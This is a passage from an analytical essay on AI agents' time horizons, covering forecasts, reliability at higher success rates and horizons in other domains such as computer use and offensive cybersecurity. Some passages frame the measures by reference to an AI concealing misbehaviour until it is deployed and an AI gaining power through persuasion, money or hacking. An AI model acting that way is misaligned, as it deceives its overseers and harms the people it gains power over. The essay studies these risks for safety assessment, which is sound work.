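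This result fits the TH1.1 trend, whose doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) is well inside the new interval. The update is therefore no evidence that progress sped up again during 2026. It is evidence against a return to the old seven-month pace, as long as the estimated task lengths are about right. If METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the best models' horizons are one doubling too high, METR dates their abilities 3.6 months too early, and the true doubling time is longer.

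### Where the trend might go

If the trend continues, the horizon will reach 200 hours in July 2027. METR calls this projection naive because it assumes the trend will not change. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at 3.6 months each. Using the ends of METR's interval for the doubling time gives a date between April and October 2027, before allowing for any error in the 40 hours. Agents would then be at the top of TH2, and METR would need longer tasks to measure further progress.

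Forecasts based on the older trend have proved too slow. In April 2026, Lee assumed a doubling every six or seven months and expected models to reach week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. GPT-6 Astra could already complete tasks of about a week in 2026.

On 14 January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, to allow for the possibility that progress had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Five weeks later METR published its result for Opus 4.6. The corrected figure of 12 hours was already half of Cotra's median, with ten months of the year left. In March Cotra judged the forecast much too low and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by December on software tasks like METR's.

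The November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and far below the March guess. We can't tell from it which forecast was better, since it comes from a different mix of tasks and METR doesn't test every model. But it is a reason to be cautious about revising a forecast because of one result from a saturated suite.

Some forecasters expect growth faster than exponential, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, argued that METR's data might fit a curve of this kind, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For models released up to March 2025, METR had found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or such a curve. It also saw no sign of the levelling-off that would justify an S-shaped curve.

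*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* agrees that the faster-than-exponential claim is not yet well supported on METR's measure. It finds more support for the claim when it compares agents' success rates with people's at each task length. METR requires the same success rate at every length, although people also fail more often on long tasks. But the comparison depends on METR's records of failed human attempts, and many baseliners had little incentive to persist with a long task.

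A stronger reason to expect acceleration is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. METR examined this inside Anthropic. Its main conclusion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI research done by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

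Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The assessment also tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, so a doubling in the pace of ECI gains need not halve the doubling time of horizons. The public horizon data are also inconclusive, because half of TH1.1's 4.3-month doubling time would be just over two months, which is barely inside the interval METR gave in November.

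Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models do more research work, more work produces more research progress, and that progress yields better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first link but only slightly strengthen the case for the second. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power is evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Some improvements in algorithms may also appear only in larger training runs. On the third link, Davidson notes that some recent progress came because improvements, such as those in reinforcement learning, had become easier to find.

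Reinforcement learning also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and most of METR's time-horizon tasks are of this type. A company that used a small share of its computing power for reinforcement learning could increase that amount many times over in a year or two, but once the share is large, the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. If so, the fast growth since 2024 was a one-off gain, and the doubling time should lengthen back towards seven months. The November update shows no sign of this yet, though its interval is too wide to reveal a mild slowdown.

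Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to any extrapolation from benchmarks, arguing that company records of real work show much shorter horizons. Naam's comparison uses horizons that analysts infer from ECI scores. This method gives the best model on 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. If that model's curve had the same slope as GPT-5's, its 50% horizon would be nearly 150 hours, several times what METR reported for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the gap Naam finds may therefore come from converting ECI scores to horizons rather than from METR's measurements.

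Beyond a few weeks, the meaning of a horizon also becomes less clear. Cotra observes that one person has to do a one-hour debugging job, whereas a team can divide up most projects that take months. Very few tasks seem intrinsically a year long. Cotra mentions a possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year, but suspects most large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring tasks by how long a large team would need for them.

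If Cotra is right, agents that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others carrying it out. The horizon could then rise sharply without any single agent getting much better at long tasks. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written records don't capture. It might take two months to divide a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without that understanding.

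## Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% and beyond

An agent with a 40-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks of that length. METR chose the 50% rate for its headline figure because it is the easiest to estimate robustly, according to Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of failure.

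### One attempt or many

Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of them have to work, and the system gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the plan about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it completes the plan 11% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. To complete the plan half the time, it needs a 93% success rate on each step. Carlsmith gives an example of this kind of plan, in which a system behaves well for long enough to be deployed and a single slip could give it away.

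Other plans can work even if some attempts fail. A system looking for a flaw in software can try hundreds of times and test each result, and it needs only one success. If each try had an independent 50% chance of success, five tries would give the system a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so unlimited retries with a perfect check would solve at most two thirds of them. It always succeeded on about another third, so it would succeed five times in a row on at least a third of the tasks. If each attempt were an independent coin flip, it would do so on only 3%.

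The pattern holds across models. If runs were independent and METR's curves were right, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task should be all successes or all failures. Fithian found that 83% were. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a related calculation by Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for succeeding four times in a row is on average about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If runs were independent, an agent would need an 84% chance of success on each to have a 50% chance of four in a row, and on a curve like GPT-5's this would shorten the horizon almost eightfold.

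Consistent failures are easier to plan around than random ones, as long as the agent can tell in advance which tasks it will fail. METR's runs don't test whether agents can do this.

### The horizon at any success rate

Solving METR's curve for task length gives the horizon at success rate p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Here h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. At a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1, so t equals h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4 and at 99% it is 1/99, and the slope determines how much these fractions shorten the horizon. With GPT-5's slope of about 0.82, the 99% horizon is 137 minutes multiplied by about 0.0036, or roughly half a minute.

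Ord's half-life paper uses a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every h minutes added to the task's length, so h is both the agent's half-life and its 50% horizon. The horizon at success rate p is h multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5.

This model explains why being able to do a day's work doesn't mean an agent can do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The predicted chance is the same whether an hour's work is described as one task, six ten-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

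Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. That would be a serious weakness in a planner, since much of the value of a world model is that it lets the planner notice when a step has gone wrong and choose another.

METR's human baseliners did not fit the constant-failure-rate model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability, which could produce the same result.

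### Ord's change of mind

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026 after a re-analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

p = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. As the task goes on, the failure rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

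Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout, but k changed little between generations. When k is below 1, agents do better than Ord's first model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, so high reliability is harder to reach than Ord had thought.

The table applies all three curves to GPT-5. The Weibull curve passes through the same two published horizons as METR's curve, which requires a k of about 0.67.

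| Required success rate | METR's curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.7 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The published 80% horizon of 25 minutes is evidence against the constant rate, which predicts 44 minutes. The evidence was weaker when Ord proposed the constant-rate model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the predicted 19 minutes was within the margin of error. The gap was much larger for the later Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours. The figure in METR's data was only a little over one hour.

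GPT-5's slope is less certain than the table suggests. The 25-minute figure for its 80% horizon predates METR's March 2026 correction, which generally raised 80% horizons. Zhao refitted the original suite's data and found a slope of 1.11 for GPT-5. If the 50% horizon stays at 137 minutes, that slope gives 39 minutes at 80% and a little over two minutes at 99%, which is close to what Ord's first model predicts. The half-minute figure for 99% could easily be too short by a factor of four.

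Zhao's slopes are above 1 for 15 of 32 models on the original suite but for only one of 20 on TH1.1. A constant failure rate is therefore a tolerable approximation for many models on the original suite but a poor one for most models on TH1.1.

METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data almost equally well, though Ord says METR's fits slightly better. They also did about equally well in METR's test, which predicted results on task families left out of the fit. They differ where there is least data. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, although for GPT-5 the difference is only a factor of two if both curves pass through the published horizons. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

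### Does the risk of failure fall as an agent works?

Hamilton's result could reflect planning ability or just differences between tasks. An agent that gets through the first hour of a task may be less likely to fail in the second because it has understood the problem or learned to fix its mistakes. But METR's curve combines results from different tasks of different lengths, so it can flatten out even if the failure rate within each task never changes.

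If half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, the agent's average success rate on four-hour tasks is 41%. With a single constant failure rate, doubling the length to eight hours would square the success rate, giving 17%. The average is instead 29%, because almost all the successes at that length come from the easy tasks. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent became more reliable as it went along.

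Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves more generally that any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less could come either from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks in which the failure rate rises. No amount of extra data of the same kind would distinguish the two explanations.

Repeated runs of the same task add some information because they show how much tasks differ from one another. Zhao used them to re-analyse METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling failure rate in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models on the original suite, including GPT-5, the results suggested a rising failure rate. This reading depends on the early steps of a long task being as hard as the same steps in a short one.

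Zhao tested the assumption on a chain of arithmetic. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with the next entries. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right about 32 percentage points less often when the chain had 96 steps than when it ended at 48.

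The longer lists in the prompt explained most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. A long task can therefore be harder from its first step, and in the final results this looks the same as mistakes that build up along the way.

Both models were small, and neither used tools or acted as an agent, so the results may not carry over to METR's tasks. Still, the experiment undermines Ord's reading of a constant rate as a sign that agents can't recover from mistakes, and of a falling rate as a sign that they can. Zhao suggests that benchmark designers record whether each run is still correct at a few fixed checkpoints, which would show where runs go wrong.

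### Why METR stops at 80%

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. It says a 99% figure would require many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Choices of method and broken tasks would also affect the result more.

GPT-5's 99% horizon is about half a minute, which is at the top of the range of SWAA's single-step tasks, and tasks that short don't require much planning. One broken task among the 66 in SWAA would also limit an otherwise perfect model to a 98.5% success rate, below the required 99%.

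Even people might not reach the highest thresholds. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. One alternative curve METR tried multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for such lapses. Predicted success on that curve can't exceed 99.5%, even for the shortest tasks, so it has no 99.9% horizon.

The 80% horizon is also sensitive to the shape of the curve. Careless failures on easy tasks raise a strong model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, and the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons fell from roughly ten to about four.

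To deal with these lapses, some of METR's alternatives give all models the same slope or use curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks. Others reduce the penalty for confident predictions that turn out wrong, or average the success rates on tasks of similar length without a formula. Reasonable choices lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Errors in the human times also tend to lower 80% horizons, so the real gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is probably narrower than in METR's published figures. However, leaving out the public tasks as a check lowers the 80% horizons of most recent models, which is evidence for the opposite.

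Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests why short tasks cause trouble. An HCAST task is something like a chain of SWAA steps, so small differences in reliability per step become large differences over the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of twenty-step tasks, and one at 97% completes 54%. Success should then fall more steeply with length among HCAST tasks than among SWAA tasks. A single curve fitted to both has to compromise between the two slopes, so the easy tasks distort estimates for the hard ones.

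### How long higher reliability takes

Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter but seems to have little effect on how fast it grows. In METR's original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, according to Ord's half-life paper. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

If so, requiring a higher success rate only delays when agents reach a given task length. GPT-5's published 50% horizon is about five and a half times its 80% horizon, a gap of two and a half doublings. At the 3.6 months per doubling that METR estimated in November 2026, agents would take about nine months to close that gap. Getting from 50% to 99% takes eight doublings on METR's curve and six if the failure rate is constant, so the delay would be around two years either way. Ord originally estimated about four years for the same gap,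 because horizons were then doubling every seven months.

GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, its horizon is a little over seven hours at 80% and between eight and nine minutes at 99%. The constant-rate model gives about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. These figures are rough, since GPT-6 Astra's slope could be quite different from GPT-5's, but both curves put its 99% horizon under an hour.

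Individual models can also depart from the common trend. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A new record at 50% may therefore bring little improvement for someone who needs reliability. Uncertainty about the slope affects any comparison at 80%, including Naam's comparison with company records.

### Equal doublings and equal gains

Treating higher reliability as a delay of a certain number of doublings assumes that each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty. Fithian's re-analysis is evidence against this, because it found that tasks hardly got harder for AI as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of all the models that tried it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. On all 12 measures, this approach predicted success on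 task families left out of the fit better than METR's curve with a shared slope.

METR estimated horizons of between 2 and 15 minutes for six models, all inside the flat stretch. Fithian's method changed these estimates considerably and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals.

The flat stretch also makes horizons there very sensitive to the required success rate. If 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard, an agent succeeds at both about equally often, and a slightly stricter requirement can cut its horizon from 25 minutes to 5. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies in this range. But the effect may be small for the strongest models, since Fithian's curves for them nearly coincide with the simpler curves.

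Nobody knows what the relationship looks like beyond 30 hours. For METR's TH2 tasks, Fithian warns that it could have another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, at longer task lengths, and that checks on a straight-line model would not reveal it. A rise from 40 hours to 80 might therefore be a small improvement or a very large one.

Fithian also computed an ability score for each model without using time directly. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be a better measure of general ability on the suite than of the length of task an agent can complete. That would make them less useful for studying planning, since their appeal was the connection to task length.

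Lewis argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, so replacing time with an ability score does not produce them either. Each extra degree on a temperature scale is the same amount hotter, but exam marks don't work this way. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but it would be absurd to call that person 50% better. An ability score can be built so that equal steps multiply the odds of passing a test item by the same amount, but it then measures success at test items, which may relate to the underlying capability in many different ways.

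Time horizons have the same flaw, as Lewis shows with two versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes of horizon were units of capability, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the gain is much smaller, at 1.3 compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

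Doublings give the more believable picture. Lewis suggests this is because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A child may take many times longer than an adult to do a multiplication, and an adult may need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student answers quickly, but few people would say the student is thousands of times better at maths. The exponential growth in horizons might then reflect how human completion times work rather than how fast AI is improving. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen much more steadily, by about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon.

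There is a reasonable reply, which Lewis partly grants. METR timed people separately from the AI runs, so the exponential relationship is a finding, not something built into the scale. Time also matters in itself, because employers pay for work by the hour and an agent that can do a week's work is useful in ways that one limited to an hour is not. Lewis answers that horizon and usefulness are only loosely linked. Coding agents changed the way many programmers work without any visible break in METR's trend at that point.

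Lewis also questions the apparent acceleration of 2024. The share of tasks completed began to rise faster at around 25%, roughly the point where models had completed the SWAA tasks and were starting to complete HCAST tasks. Lewis suggests, only as a possibility, that HCAST separates strong models from weak ones more sharply, which would make steady progress seem to speed up at that point. This could explain one change of pace, but not any further acceleration among models that already complete many of the longer tasks.

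The choice of scale doesn't change how the models rank. Opus 4.6 completes more of METR's long tasks than Opus 4.5 does. But although its horizon is about two and a half times as long, that doesn't mean it is two and a half times as good at planning.

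## Time horizons outside software engineering

METR describes its tasks as "primarily" software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but gives no percentage. A minority are other tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia. Newer tasks have not broadened the mix much. Those that METR (2026) added in January also came from HCAST, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues focuses on abilities relevant to AI research.

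This matters because an AI system trying to gain power over people would probably need to do more than write code. It might have to persuade someone to give it access, raise money, organise people who don't know its aims, or get things done in the physical world. A system could plan well in a codebase, where it can run a test and see the result in seconds, but badly when dealing with people, whose reactions it can't test in advance. Time horizons on software tasks are still relevant, since Carlsmith lists hacking among the tasks that bring power. But a long horizon in one field doesn't guarantee a long horizon in another. Chess engines can only play chess, though they plausibly have horizons of years, as Tamay Besiroglu has observed.

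### METR's cross-domain study

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tested whether the software trend holds in other domains. It used nine existing benchmarks and ran almost no new experiments. The benchmarks had public scores for many models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans were often based on little evidence. Thomas Kwa, one of the authors, drew on practice for job interviews to estimate that competitive programming problems take 8 minutes if easy, 20 if medium and 40 if hard. For MATH, a set of competition maths problems, Kwa attempted 28 and solved 24. For a mock version of the AIME, an American maths contest, Kwa divided the 180 minutes allowed among the 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. The times for OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on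 a desktop computer, came from the lengths of recorded demonstrations.

For some benchmarks, METR also divided the human time by the share of people who succeed. A ten-minute problem that half of people solve then counts as 20 minutes, the expected total time if people tried it one after another until someone solved it. METR does not make this adjustment for its own suite.

METR fitted its usual curve to benchmarks that reported results at several levels of difficulty, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Many benchmarks report only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR used the average slope from its own suite, on which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and calculated the horizon that would produce the observed score.

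OSWorld scores can be converted into a rough time horizon. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on why long horizons have not led to more automation, people complete about 73% of OSWorld tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, and the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Dividing 112 seconds by 73% gives just over two and a half minutes. If every task were that long, a score of 40% would imply a 50% horizon of about a minute and a half.

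On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. It was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a much steeper slope, where it overstated the growth in horizons.

| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon, early to mid 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
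| Maths and science questions | MATH, mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla owners' reports | – | About 20 months |
| Online video questions | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful figure | – |

METR found no domain in which time horizons clearly grow slower than exponentially, so software was not an outlier. Doubling times ranged from about three months on the mock AIME to 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. The Tesla figure is based on the distance cars cover before a driver has to take over. It may reflect one company more than the whole field, since METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but could not get the data.

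The maths and science results make it less clear that time horizons measure planning. A model answers these questions by reasoning, without having to act and respond to the outcome. Yet its horizon on them was about as long as on METR's agent tasks and grew about as fast. Rein hoped that timing people who already have the expertise would bring the measure closer to agency, but this similarity suggests that horizons mostly track a broader improvement in the models. Planning may be part of that improvement, but the growth rate alone can't show that it is.

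### Why computer use lags

Much of the 50-fold gap in time horizons between programming and clicking through menus on the original OSWorld benchmark was probably due to agents' difficulty seeing where to click, rather than worse planning. The benchmark's creators examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often wrote out detailed, correct steps and then clicked on the wrong spot, which the creators described as "strong planning but weak execution". METR noted that this might not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure as text.

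By 2026 the clicking problem was largely solved. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of OSWorld, so the benchmark's creators built a harder one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, 48 times the original benchmark's median. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

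Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of these tasks, more than any other model, though it earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Completion rates fell towards zero on the longest tasks. The agents handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

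These failures are much more directly relevant to Carlsmith's condition than a misplaced click. An agent that misses the new email is acting on an outdated model of its situation, and one that guesses instead of asking has not noticed that its model is incomplete.

METR's shortcut gives a rough 50% horizon for *OSWorld 2.0*, which does not report one. If every task took the median 1.6 hours, a completion rate of 20.6% would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes. The horizon for computer use was around two minutes in March 2025, so it grew about tenfold in 15 months, or doubled every four and a half months. Software horizons had already reached 12 hours with the earlier Opus 4.6, at least 36 times as long. On this estimate, computer use is improving about as fast as software but not catching up. However, the two computer-use benchmarks differ in more than task length, and the new one deliberately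 includes situations that agents find hard.

### Cybersecurity

More researchers have measured time horizons in hacking than in any other field outside general software. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters applied METR's method to five benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. Peters later listed the weaknesses of this work in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Each model had one attempt per task, AI helped estimate most of the human completion times, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into prepared systems to find hidden text.

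Two later studies used more human experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons at 80% success, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

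| Study | Example horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 6 minutes at 50%, best models | About 5 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 16 minutes at 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | About 3 hours at 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |

The doubling times agree much more closely than the horizons. Lyptus's three-hour horizon is almost five doublings above Peters's six minutes, but Opus 4.6 was released only about seven months after Peters's study. Growth alone would have required a doubling about every six weeks, which neither study found, so most of the difference must come from the tasks, human completion times and set-up. On METR's suite, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, four times what Lyptus measured, though Lyptus's limit of two million tokens may explain some of the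 gap.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite can no longer show where the model starts to fail. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which an agent must carry out a whole attack. These test planning better than separate exercises do, because each step depends on what the agent has already found and gained. One range has 32 steps and would take an expert about 14 hours. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. The best single run in AISI's comparison of seven models reached step 22, which would take an expert only about six hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack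 in six of ten attempts.

The networks had no active defenders, and the agent started with access to them. A plan that works on such a network may fail against a real target, where defenders can notice the attack and respond.

Cybersecurity is a weak test of whether the software trend generalises, because METR's suite already contains hacking tasks and AISI itself describes software engineering as a related but broader set of skills. Given this overlap, it is unsurprising that AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's data at the same success rate.

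Most of these studies take their human times from small groups of experts or from estimates. A live competition is a cheaper source. *Cyber Apocalypse*, a hacking contest in March 2025, attracted 8,129 human teams, and *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used the times of the top 1% to calculate a 50% horizon. The best of four AI agents finished in the top 10% of all teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. Contestants are trying hard to win, so their times avoid some of the doubts about METR's paid baseliners.

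### Where length does not predict difficulty

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for the agent. METR found that questions about long videos are only slightly harder than questions about short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

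Part of the reason could be that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material. To check this, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that a question depends on. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

METR's explanation is that a question about an hour of video needs few more steps than a question about a minute of it. Video length is also a poor predictor of how long a person needs to answer, since they can skip through the video. For any time horizon, task length can measure planning ability when longer tasks have more steps that depend on one another, but tasks can be long for other reasons.

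A close link between length and difficulty doesn't prove that there are such steps either. On LiveCodeBench, success falls so steeply from the easy problems to the hard ones that, if it fell with length at the same rate as on METR's suite, the hard problems would have to take people 40 times as long. Kwa estimates that they take five times as long. METR suspects that the hard problems are also harder in ways unrelated to length, perhaps because they need a cleverer idea.

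SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs, each with the price a client paid. Price should roughly reflect the hours of work, yet it did not significantly predict whether o1 succeeded. This result is more awkward because the tasks are so similar to METR's own, and in January 2026 METR still had no explanation for it.

The largest study of this relationship, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary office work. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, keeping those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected responses from 41 models. People with experience of the relevant job rated whether a manager would accept each response without edits, and reported how long the task takes.

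The models' responses were acceptable 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. The odds of failure were about 1.3 times as high for a task ten times as long, compared with about 6.5 times as high on METR's curve for GPT-5. Mertens and colleagues detected no effect of length in roughly half of the job families. Errors in the reported task times would flatten the relationship, but the gap between the two figures is large.

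A horizon is close to meaningless when the curve is this flat. The fitted line for all models gives a horizon of about 100 hours at 50% success and about four minutes at 70%. The flatness also affects the doubling time, which Mertens and colleagues estimate at 2.7 months, shorter than most estimates for software. On their curve, a model doubles its horizon by improving its success rate by only about two percentage points, compared with about 14 on GPT-5's curve. Success rates describe the progress better, and for the leading models they rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

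### Persuasion, business and other social tasks

No published horizon study seems to cover negotiation, persuasion or running a business. Mertens and colleagues come closest, since their tasks include management and community and social service, and the flat pattern holds there too. But their models only wrote text for someone to judge. Writing a good proposal is different from negotiating with someone who has their own plans and may lie.

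Vending-Bench has an agent run a simulated business, but the length of its runs in tokens can't be converted into a time horizon. Few benchmarks of any kind report how long people take to complete the tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, argues that horizon measurement can't spread to new fields until more benchmarks report these times.

None of the tasks in METR's suite involve back-and-forth with a person. METR acknowledges that this makes very long horizons hard to interpret, because most work that takes months requires collaboration. If an AI had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could do a three-year project on its own or would need regular feedback from a manager. METR's cross-domain study also tested almost none of the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United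 States.

Physical work has slightly more data. In its January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software tasks.

### A general ability, or tasks that are easy to train on

The similar growth rates across software, maths, science questions and computer use could mean that one general ability is improving in all of them. If so, agents should also be getting better at planning in fields that nobody has measured, even if they started far behind there. METR similarly forecast in 2025 that, in fields where AI could then replace people only for seconds or minutes at a time, horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years.

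In nearly all the domains with fast growth, unlike in persuasion and management, software can easily check the answers, which makes these domains well suited to reinforcement learning. METR raised this problem itself, along with the possibility that researchers tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. In January it added that making automatically scored tasks that don't overstate real-world ability would require building more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

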